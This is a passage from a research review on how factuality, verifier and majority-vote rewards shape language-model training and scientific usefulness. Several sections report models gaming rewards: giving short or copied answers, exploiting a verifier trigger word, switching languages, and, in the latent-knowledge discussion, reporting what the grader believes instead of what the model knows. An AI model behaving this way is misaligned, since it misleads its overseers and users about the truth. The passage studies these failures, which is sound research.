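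Counting contradictions instead of missing support doesn't solve the problem on its own. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried rewarding the percentage of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The model again learned to raise its score by adding true but less relevant statements. Adding them doesn't increase the Binary RAR reward, because an answer without contradictions already gets the full reward.

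Binary RAR has a different weakness, which is that leaving out any claim that might be flagged as a contradiction improves an answer's odds of passing. If each claim has a 2% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims passes 55% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 75%. In one experiment with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

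If a reward requires support from a supplied document, a model can also copy the document's sentences, which is the safest strategy. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models trained for faithfulness exploit the reward this way, and that common defenses only lead them to exploit it in other ways. A copied answer can be perfectly faithful, but it leaves out any correct information that isn't in the document.

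### Rewarding what the model can already say

The rewards described so far check claims against documents during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does most of this checking beforehand. Its method, KLCF, has the original model answer each training question eight times, splits the answers into claims, and checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist for that question. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a second model to estimate whether a claim is true.

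During reinforcement learning, the reward combines three main scores: the share of all checklist items that the answer gets right, the share it gets right among the items it addresses, and the average truth estimate for all its claims. The best version weighted these ¼, ¼ and ½.

The checklist can help a correct answer that the model rarely gives. If the model states a fact in 10% of its answers, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight samples contains it. If Wikipedia supports the fact and it stays on the checklist, training then rewards the model for stating it every time. SelfCheckGPT, by contrast, counts an answer's rarity against it.

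KLCF also handles undocumented claims more carefully than the probes of Obeso and colleagues, whose training labels counted such claims as hallucinations. If Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes a claim, KLCF leaves it out of both the checklist and the training examples, so the second model doesn't directly learn to treat undocumented claims as false. But it must still score such claims during training, and nobody has reported how well it does so.

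The three scores can conflict. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B using only the truth estimate, the share of supported claims on the LongWiki benchmark rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, which measures how many supported facts the answers contain, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. When they used all three scores, the share of supported claims rose only to 55.2%, but recall rose to 0.68 instead of falling, because the training also rewarded coverage.

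Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on the original model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, though checking against Wikipedia should reduce this risk. The method also deliberately discourages claims that go beyond the original model's knowledge. It can lead the model to state a truth more often than it did before, but it isn't designed to help the model find new ones.

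### Probes as rewards

A probe can supply the reward more cheaply than a search engine and a large judge. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire trained several probes on the internal activity of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels by using web search to judge whether each claim was supported.

When the probes flag a claim, the model must maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

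The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself, and another 13 came from retracting or correcting flagged claims. The other 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

Unlike the model trained with Binary RAR, this one didn't improve by saying less. The original model made an average of 63.6 checkable claims per answer, and the trained model made 63.4 without the inserted corrections and 59.1 with them. These averages don't show whether the trained model replaced unusual claims with safer ones.

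The system could still discourage some true claims. Gemini classified between 12% and 15% of the flagged claims as supported, so the model sometimes had to reconsider a documented truth. The evaluation can miss undocumented truths just as the training can, because Prasad and colleagues used essentially the same Gemini procedure for both. They also audited the labels by hand, but their results don't include a separate figure for true claims that the search failed to support.

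### Rewarding coverage with a rubric

A reward can also specify what a good answer should include. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models list the key points for each question and a third combine the lists into a rubric. They compared a reward for covering the rubric against a strict reward that was 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise.

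Models trained with the strict reward learned to say less. On Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but rubric coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The model also got worse at creative writing, where its win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11%. In early runs with a DeepSeek model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones.

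Rewarding only the rubric raised Qwen3-4B's coverage to 0.55 and its creative-writing win rate to 38%, but only 10% of its answers were fully supported. The best compromise weighted full support at 0.5, the rubric at 0.4 and a comparison with the original model's answer at 0.1. It raised full support to 27%, coverage to 0.50 and the creative-writing win rate to 29%.

Rubrics reduce the incentive to give short answers, but they don't directly reward unexpected content. Models generate the list of key points a good answer should contain, so a true point missing from the list earns no credit for coverage. A true sentence can also lower the reward if the judge marks it as unsupported. Adding one such sentence to an otherwise fully supported answer subtracts 0.5 from the combined reward, while covering one more point on a rubric with ten required points adds only about 0.03.

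## When do scoring errors push a model toward the consensus answer?

Scoring errors push a model toward the consensus when a common mistake earns a higher average reward than a correct but unexpected answer. This can happen when a verifier's errors depend on how conventional an answer is, most clearly when the reward is based on the model's own majority vote. Errors that affect all answers equally mostly slow learning, because correct answers still earn more.

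### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects any correct answer with probability *b*. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

*expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c*

If a checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones, wrong answers earn an average reward of *a* and correct ones earn 1 − *b*. Correct answers therefore earn more as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and uses the factor 1 − *a* − *b* to describe how much of the training signal survives. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, a factor of 0.90. A language model that judged answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2%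 of correct ones, a factor of 0.50.

Models can learn despite a lot of random scoring error. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowered the factor to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. When they flipped half the rewards, the factor was zero and the model failed to learn.

The formula doesn't predict everything. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although a factor of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. In another study, which fixed the amount of training and penalized the model for moving away from its original version, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections. With the factor held at 0.3, a coding model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when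 most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Random errors can therefore be harmful, but they follow no pattern a model could learn, so they don't particularly push it toward conventional answers.

### Errors that depend on surprise

Now suppose the verifier rejects surprising truths 70% of the time and accepts conventional errors 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 for the truth and 0.4 for the error, so training favors the error.

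Overall error rates can hide this problem. Suppose that 5% of correct answers are surprising, and that the verifier rejects 5% of the other correct answers. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers are conventional errors, and that the verifier accepts 2% of the other wrong answers. It then rejects about 8% of all correct answers and accepts about 6% of all wrong ones, which gives a healthy factor of 0.86. Training would work well on most questions, but where a conventional error competes with a surprising correct answer, the model would learn the error.

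A small difference in reward can strongly favor the error. In the ideal case described in the previous section, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the error over the truth by *e*^(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. That factor is about 2.7 if β is 0.1 and about 22,000 if β is 0.01.

Gupta and Joshi don't report how often verifiers reject correct but surprising answers, and the nearest figures concern difficulty. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The verifier also caught fewer wrong answers as the model that wrote them became stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. If the 49.0% and 17% rates applied to the same questions, a wrong answer would earn an average reward of 0.83 and a correct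 one 0.51. But the two rates come from separate comparisons made outside training, and a correct answer to a hard problem isn't necessarily surprising.

Experiments show that models learn to exploit or avoid a verifier's consistent errors. In one arithmetic task, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A similar trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it didn't earn enough reward. When a verifier rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A model can switch languages and still give the correct answer, but if the verifier rejects the claim itself, the model can pass only by giving a different answer or none.

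In the closest test of conventional errors, researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given, so the answer keys contained mistakes the model was already prone to make. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The trained model was also less likely than the original to find the correct answer at least once in several attempts. We would expect this if training had removed correct answers that the original model gave only occasionally.

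Some training methods adjust for a verifier's known error rates. One of them failed on these faulty keys even when given the exact rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question or the answer. Adding more judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they often made the same mistakes.

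### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on questions that have no answer key. The model answers each question many times. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This majority-vote reward uses the consensus among the model's own answers in place of a key.

Suppose nine of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other seven give the correct one. The verifier accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the factor is −1. By the advantage formula given earlier, each wrong rollout gets about +0.88 and each correct rollout about −1.13. The wrong answer becomes more likely and will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

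TTRL can still work when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose four of the 16 rollouts share a wrong answer, three are correct, and the other nine are wrong in different ways. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, but those nine rollouts rightly get no reward, so nine of the 16 rewards are accurate. At the start of one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school competition.

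A weak majority can do damage quickly, as Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, explain. If *f* is the share of rollouts that get the reward, then:

*advantage of each rewarded rollout = √((1 − f) / f)*

Each winning rollout's normalized advantage is 0.88 when nine of 16 rollouts win the vote, but 1.73 when only four do. Training therefore reinforces each of these rollouts more strongly when the winning group is smaller, even though a smaller group is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

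More rollouts don't solve the problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish wrong majorities caused by unlucky sampling from those caused by a model that is more likely to give the wrong answer. Extra rollouts make the first kind of error less likely and the second more likely. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 79% of the time with 15 rollouts and about 95% of the time with 63.

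The majority answer is also wrong much more often on harder questions, as Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Gupta and Joshi cite rates of 26% for MATH-500 and 73% for the harder AIME 2024.

### How correct answers disappear

An average score can rise while a model becomes less accurate on many problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem while three small models trained on their own majority votes. Across the models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Most of the improvement came from giving correct answers more consistently on problems the models could already solve.

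The effect was strongest in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and learned 0.2%. Its average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of the declines were probably partial. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% of the problems and learned 0.4%.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the early period of training when a correct answer can still win the majority vote. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama-3.2-3B got worse or never succeeded, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at first and almost none by the final third of training. The majority answer changed often during the early period and then settled, and the model rarely recovered if it settled on a wrong answer.

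The period in which training could favor correct answers was clearest on problems that a model initially got right 30% to 70% of the time. It barely appeared when initial accuracy was close to zero. If a model seldom gives a true answer, training may therefore work against that answer from the start.

Longer training can make the whole model worse. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. They also report that with large training sets, every reward a model derived from its own answers eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

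### Repairing the vote

Some proposed repairs bring in outside evidence. In Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, a language model turns the reasoning in each rollout into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts for more than one vote. On AIME 2024, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8%.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to judge answers, using labeled questions from elsewhere and giving extra weight to examples of wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. During TTRL, the judge checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no rollout gets a reward. This method beat plain voting in all nine settings, and in one it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 from 20.2% to 24.8%. On one set of 92,160 responses,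 the judge reduced false acceptances by 73% but increased false rejections.

The other fixes use only the model's own output. SCRL, a method from Yan and colleagues, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty. SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 16.8% to 26.9% but lowered some other scores. For example, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.6% to 29.5% on Minerva, a science and math test.

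Lin, Kuai and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, which reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once a disputed vote has settled. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 15.6% to 24.1%.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, look for a group of rollouts that support one another. Rollouts with the same answer count for more if their reasoning is similar and the model wrote them confidently. If *m* rollouts give a wrong answer and a smaller number *n* give the correct one, then, before confidence is taken into account, the correct group wins only if:

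*similarity within the correct group > (m − 1) / (n − 1) × similarity within the wrong group*

With nine wrong rollouts and seven correct ones, the correct group's reasoning must be at least a third more similar than the wrong group's. Greater confidence in the correct rollouts lowers this threshold, but overconfidence in the wrong ones raises it. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained model, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. Its largest advantage over voting was 7.5 points.

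The table applies each method's rules to the nine-to-seven vote and to a nine-to-one vote like the one in the section on hallucination detectors.

| Method | Nine wrong, seven correct | Nine wrong, one correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | Rewards the wrong answer | Rewards the wrong answer |
| T³RL | Can reward the correct answer if the tool confirms enough of the seven | Needs a confirmed rollout to count for more than nine votes |
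| TRUER | Can reward the correct answer if the judge rejects the wrong one | Same, if the lone answer qualifies for the second check |
| SCRL | Rewards neither as the majority, and favors the one written more confidently | Rewards the wrong answer, and may penalize the correct one |
| TTRL-Guard | Gives the correct answer a small reward while the vote is unstable | Gives the correct answer nothing |
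| CoRE | Can reward the correct answer if its reasoning is similar or confident enough | Can't reward the correct answer, because it has no other rollout to support it |

The methods without outside evidence help most when the correct answer is already a sizable minority. They do little for a correct answer that appears once in ten attempts, and SCRL may make it even rarer. Methods that use outside evidence can in principle help such an answer if the tool or judge identifies it as correct.

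Training with external checks has also come close to matching training with a real answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean confirms it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct answers. Few questions outside mathematics can be checked this strictly.

These studies mostly tested models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on mathematics, and some of the gains are small in absolute terms. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so an improvement from 15.8% to 20.8% means solving one or two more problems. Some test problems may also have been in the models' training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even random rewards raised the Qwen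 model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Improvements on newer tests, such as AIME 2025, are better evidence that a repair works.

### Learning what the grader believes

A model could also learn to predict what its grader believes and give that answer, even when it has the information to answer correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on the screen. To predict that image accurately, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to tell people.

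The obvious approach is to train the AI on questions that people can answer confidently and hope that it also answers harder ones truthfully. Christiano and colleagues describe two models that would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into terms that people understand. A "human simulator" gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training examples don't include such cases because nobody could label them reliably.

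If people do make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. It would never give a correct answer that its grader wouldn't believe. On the muon question from the first section, for example, a model could have learned the muon's half-life and still give its mean lifetime, because it has also learned that people who write such questions often confuse the two.

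Majority voting makes a true answer less common in the model's output. A human simulator, by contrast, may work out the true answer every time but never report it, so sampling more answers wouldn't reveal it.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Their counterpart to the human simulator is the "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator (a person or a program) considers most probable.

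They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn, any model that performs optimally under all conditions must be an evaluation simulator. When the evaluator is wrong, its answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, so an honest model that gave the correct answer would lose reward.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then earn the same reward throughout training. A training method that doesn't favor one over the other may produce either, so perfect feedback on a model's behavior can't guarantee honesty.

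The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model is "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally however its environment changes.
- The model and its developers describe the world using the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The model is not mistaken about what it directly observes.
- The reward depends only on things that the developers can observe.
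- The training method is indifferent between models that are equally capable in the training conditions.

The shared variables make honesty easier to define and the task simpler than it would be in practice, so the result doesn't depend on confusion over what questions mean. The assumption of indifference is more open to challenge, because real training methods tend to favor some solutions over others even when they earn the same reward. That tendency could favor honesty. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translating what the model has worked out would be the most natural way for it to answer, but they also described how training might favor the human simulator instead.

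The theorem doesn't show how likely a dishonest model is or that any existing model is an evaluation simulator. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal activity and use the results in training, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for future research.

### Can a model outdo its labels?

A model doesn't always copy the errors in its training labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than those labels. Some of the experiments above show a related effect. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards on 40% of its training questions were wrong. Mehrish and Vascon also point out that TTRL can produce a model more accurate than the majority vote used to train it.

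Most of this evidence involves random or scattered errors, which tend to cancel out, and a model gains little by predicting them. The theorem about imperfect evaluators concerns mistakes that a model can learn, so the two findings are compatible. The experiment with the model's own wrong answers comes closer to testing predictable mistakes. The faulty references lowered accuracy by less than 10 points even when every reference was supposed to be wrong, so the model evidently didn't copy them completely. About 16% of the supposedly wrong references were actually correct, because the original key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

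Two other methods avoid flawed labels. Unsupervised elicitation tries to find out which statements a model treats as true, for example by looking for a pattern in its internal activity that takes opposite values for contradictory statements. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model or probe on simple questions with reliable labels and applies it to harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with two Llama 3.1 models.

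The methods often tracked a more prominent feature instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were factually correct, but almost every method sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. In another test, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

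If other people's agreement is more prominent in a model than truth is, a method that uses no human labels can still follow the consensus. The methods were also overconfident. They scored political opinions, which have no factual answer, about as confidently as they scored math solutions.

Encouragingly, a probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. What a model learns about truth on easy questions can therefore transfer to a very different task. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods designed for weak-to-strong generalization, so their results don't show whether those methods would rely on the same misleading features.

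### Auditing the verifier

Developers can also check some of the verifier's decisions against a more trustworthy source. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that such outside information is necessary in general. Suppose every answer a verifier accepts is correct in one world, but some accepted answers are wrong in another. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the training and its records are identical. No program can tell from those records alone which world it is in.

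Their method therefore has someone audit a sample of accepted answers. It finds the change to the model that would make the audited errors more likely, reverses that change, and removes any part that would affect the overall acceptance rate before applying the result. If the verifier never rejects correct answers, any probability taken from accepted errors must then go to accepted correct answers.

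Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of about a quarter of them.

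This was a toy task with a half-billion-parameter model. The method also needs an accurate auditor throughout training, and checking less often may only delay the damage. In an earlier experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, replacing a faulty verifier with a perfect one every tenth step turned a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing a complete collapse required the perfect verifier every second step.

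For correct but unexpected answers, the main limitation is that Moya and colleagues assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and they audit only the answers it accepts. Their audit could catch a conventional error that the verifier accepted, but not a surprising correct answer that it rejected. They acknowledge that if a verifier can reject correct answers, total correctness may fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

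Other methods recheck rejected answers. TinyV, Xu and colleagues' method, uses a small language model to recheck every answer that a rule-based checker rejects. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Another method sends about 10% of rejections to a small model to estimate how often the checker is wrong. In a test where the checker's errors depended on the answer's format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

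A small model can often recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. Recognizing a correct but surprising answer is harder, because an auditor that shares the verifier's beliefs will usually confirm the verifier's rejection of it. The auditor would need evidence the verifier didn't have, such as a derivation, a program it can run or a new measurement.

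## Do these signals make models less useful for science?

It is still unclear whether factuality training makes models less useful for science. Some ways of reducing hallucination make models slightly less inventive, and some models choose biologically expected answers over answers with slightly better evidence. But none of the experiments described here trained a model with a typical factuality reward and then tested its scientific work. There is also evidence of the opposite problem, that AI judges reject too few weak ideas. In one study, training a model on experimental results improved its scientific judgment.

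The answer may differ between proposing hypotheses, judging evidence that contradicts expectations, and reporting a result that overturns the literature. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it before relying on it, but a wrong report can mislead readers directly.

A model may also learn to favor conventional ideas before any factuality training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that journals favor positive results and ideas that fit prevailing theory, so a model trained on published papers learns the consensus of each field. It cites experiments by Ding and Li (2025) in which models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. To isolate the effect of factuality training, researchers would have to compare copies of a model that differ only in that training.

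### Inventiveness and hallucination

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to reduce a model's hallucinations without further training.

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, compares the word predictions at the model's last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favors words that gained probability in between.
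- Retrieval adds related documents to the prompt.

They measured "divergent" creativity, the ability to produce varied and original ideas, on two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and it restricts the techniques a model may use. Its score is:

*divergent creativity = techniques absent from the human solutions / all techniques in the model's solution*

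CS4 has models write stories under a growing list of requirements, and its diversity score falls when a story repeats short sequences of words. The table shows changes relative to the same models without any of the three methods. The coding test covered five models and the story test covered three.

| Method | Coding | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | From 3% lower to 12.5% higher, with gains for most models | About 2% to 8% higher |
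| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | About 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | From 5% lower to 3% higher | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues had expected all three methods to reduce creativity. They suggest that checking questions lead a model to consider more alternatives, though they didn't test this. Retrieval may have had little effect because the programming problems were written as stories while the retrieved documents were mostly technical. All three methods barely changed "convergent" creativity, which on the coding test requires a working program that obeys the restrictions.

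The coding score for divergent creativity doesn't require the program to work, so it rewards unusual answers whether or not they are correct. Banerjee and colleagues describe both benchmarks as only a proxy for proposing scientific hypotheses. Their results are good evidence that reducing hallucination doesn't always make a model less inventive, but they don't show what happens in science or after training.

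Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a connection between creativity and hallucination in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one small component at a time with its average value and identified the ten components whose replacement most reduced the creativity of the models' stories. Replacing some of these ten also raised accuracy on short factual questions, clearly more than replacing randomly chosen components did.

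They then computed a "creativity direction", the average difference in the models' internal activity between stories written for a creative prompt and for an ordinary one. Adding this direction while the models answered trivia questions lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 45.0% to 33.8% in the other. Subtracting it raised accuracy to 54.2% and 50.0%, but made the stories about a quarter less surprising.

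Glazer and colleagues conclude that creativity and hallucination share internal mechanisms, but the effect on trivia may have a simpler explanation. The creative prompt told the models to avoid the most obvious storyline, and the obvious answer to a trivia question is usually right. Avoiding obvious answers in general would therefore lower accuracy on trivia, but it might raise accuracy on questions like those in TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is wrong. The experiments also tested changes to already trained models, not changes to training, and Glazer and colleagues leave open whether the tradeoff extends to scientific ideas.

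Developers could avoid the tradeoff by letting a model speculate freely and filtering its ideas afterwards. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) describes a system in which one model proposes ideas, a second criticizes them using web search, and a third condenses the criticism into constraints for the next round. Rodríguez Álvarez applied the system to desalinating water and breaking a parliamentary deadlock.

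On average, 44% of the full system's ideas were specific, feasible and distinct from one another, compared with 41% when a model answered directly and 66% when it reviewed its own answer. The full system's ideas were much more original than the direct answers, but only slightly more so than the self-reviewed ones. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only two problems, a language model rated feasibility, and the originality score measured differences in wording.

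### Too few rejections

In the largest of these studies, AI judges were too lenient rather than too strict. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and analyzed 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

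Three AI judges, all models from 2025, rated hypotheses on the same scales. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the judges placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Their scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference. Two of them also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

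These judges evidently don't reject ideas for seeming new. But nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so the ratings don't show how the judges treat surprising ideas that are correct. A lenient judge could still discourage good ideas if a developer used its scores as a reward, because the advantage formula given earlier divides by the spread of the scores. Three ideas scored 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2 get the same advantages as three scored 2, 5 and 8. The judge's ranking therefore matters more than its leniency, and these judges' scores ranked hypotheses by novelty little better than chance.

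The models were more conventional when they proposed ideas. Bao and colleagues counted how often each model predicted no effect, which is often the less expected prediction. Authors predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

To see whether later training was responsible, they compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B predicted no effect 71% and 91% less often than the base models, but the trained version of OLMo-3-7B did so 3% more often. Of the results described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of later training on hypotheses. But instruction training teaches a model much more than factuality, and the results differ across the three models.

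Predictions of no effect are only one kind of unexpected idea. On a broader measure of variety, models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as diverse as those of human authors, while the other models' hypotheses tended to resemble one another.

Scientists' preferences could also make a model more cautious. Bao and colleagues estimated that a hypothesis's rated probability influenced scientists' willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as its rated novelty did. A developer who rewarded a model for ideas that scientists wanted to pursue would probably teach it the same caution, even without a factuality check.

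### When the evidence contradicts expected biology

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) presents puzzles in which the evidence slightly favors an answer that fits expected biology less well. Twelve fictional laboratories report whether treatments raise or lower some biological measurement. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in a laboratory's records, turning increases into decreases and decreases into increases. The model must work out which laboratories' records are reversed.

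Each clue compares two laboratories' reports of the same experiment. If the reports agree, either both laboratories' records are reversed or neither is, and if they disagree, exactly one is reversed. Each puzzle has 22 of these comparisons and also gives the status of two laboratories, for a total of 24 constraints. The best answer satisfies 23 of them, the second-best satisfies 22, and the rest satisfy at most 21, which Zeevi and colleagues confirmed by scoring all 4,096 possible answers.

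In the "biology-favored" version, the second-best answer fits expected biology better than the best one, by 15 to 21 of the 44 reports. To make a neutral version, Zeevi and colleagues selected some experiments and reversed both reports of each. For example, if two laboratories reported that a treatment lowered the activity of an immune gene, the neutral version has both reporting that the treatment raised it. The laboratories still agree, so the logical constraint is the same, but the biological meaning has changed. Across the whole neutral version, the two leading answers fit expected biology about equally well.

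Each of the 48 puzzles also had a formal version, which stated the constraints directly. Two more versions used the biology-favored text and added an instruction to put the problem in formal terms. One of these also stated that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. The models worked in fresh sessions without web access or other tools, and the researchers fixed the prompts and scoring in advance.

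| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol: best-supported answer | GPT-5.6 Sol: second-best answer | Claude Opus 5: best-supported answer | Claude Opus 5: second-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal constraints | 90% | 6% | 96% | 2% |
| Text, biology favors the second-best answer | 65% | 31% | 27% | 71% |
| Text, biology neutral | 77% | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Biology-favored text, told to formalize | 88% | 10% | 44% | 56% |
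| Same, and told that experiments are paired | 85% | 8% | 92% | 8% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both solve the logic, but when the same constraints appeared as scientific text, Opus 5 usually chose the biologically expected answer. It almost never did so once the biological preference was removed. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed so little between the two versions that the difference could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the largest effect. It never found the best-supported answer when biology favored a different one, but found it 69% of the time in the neutral version.

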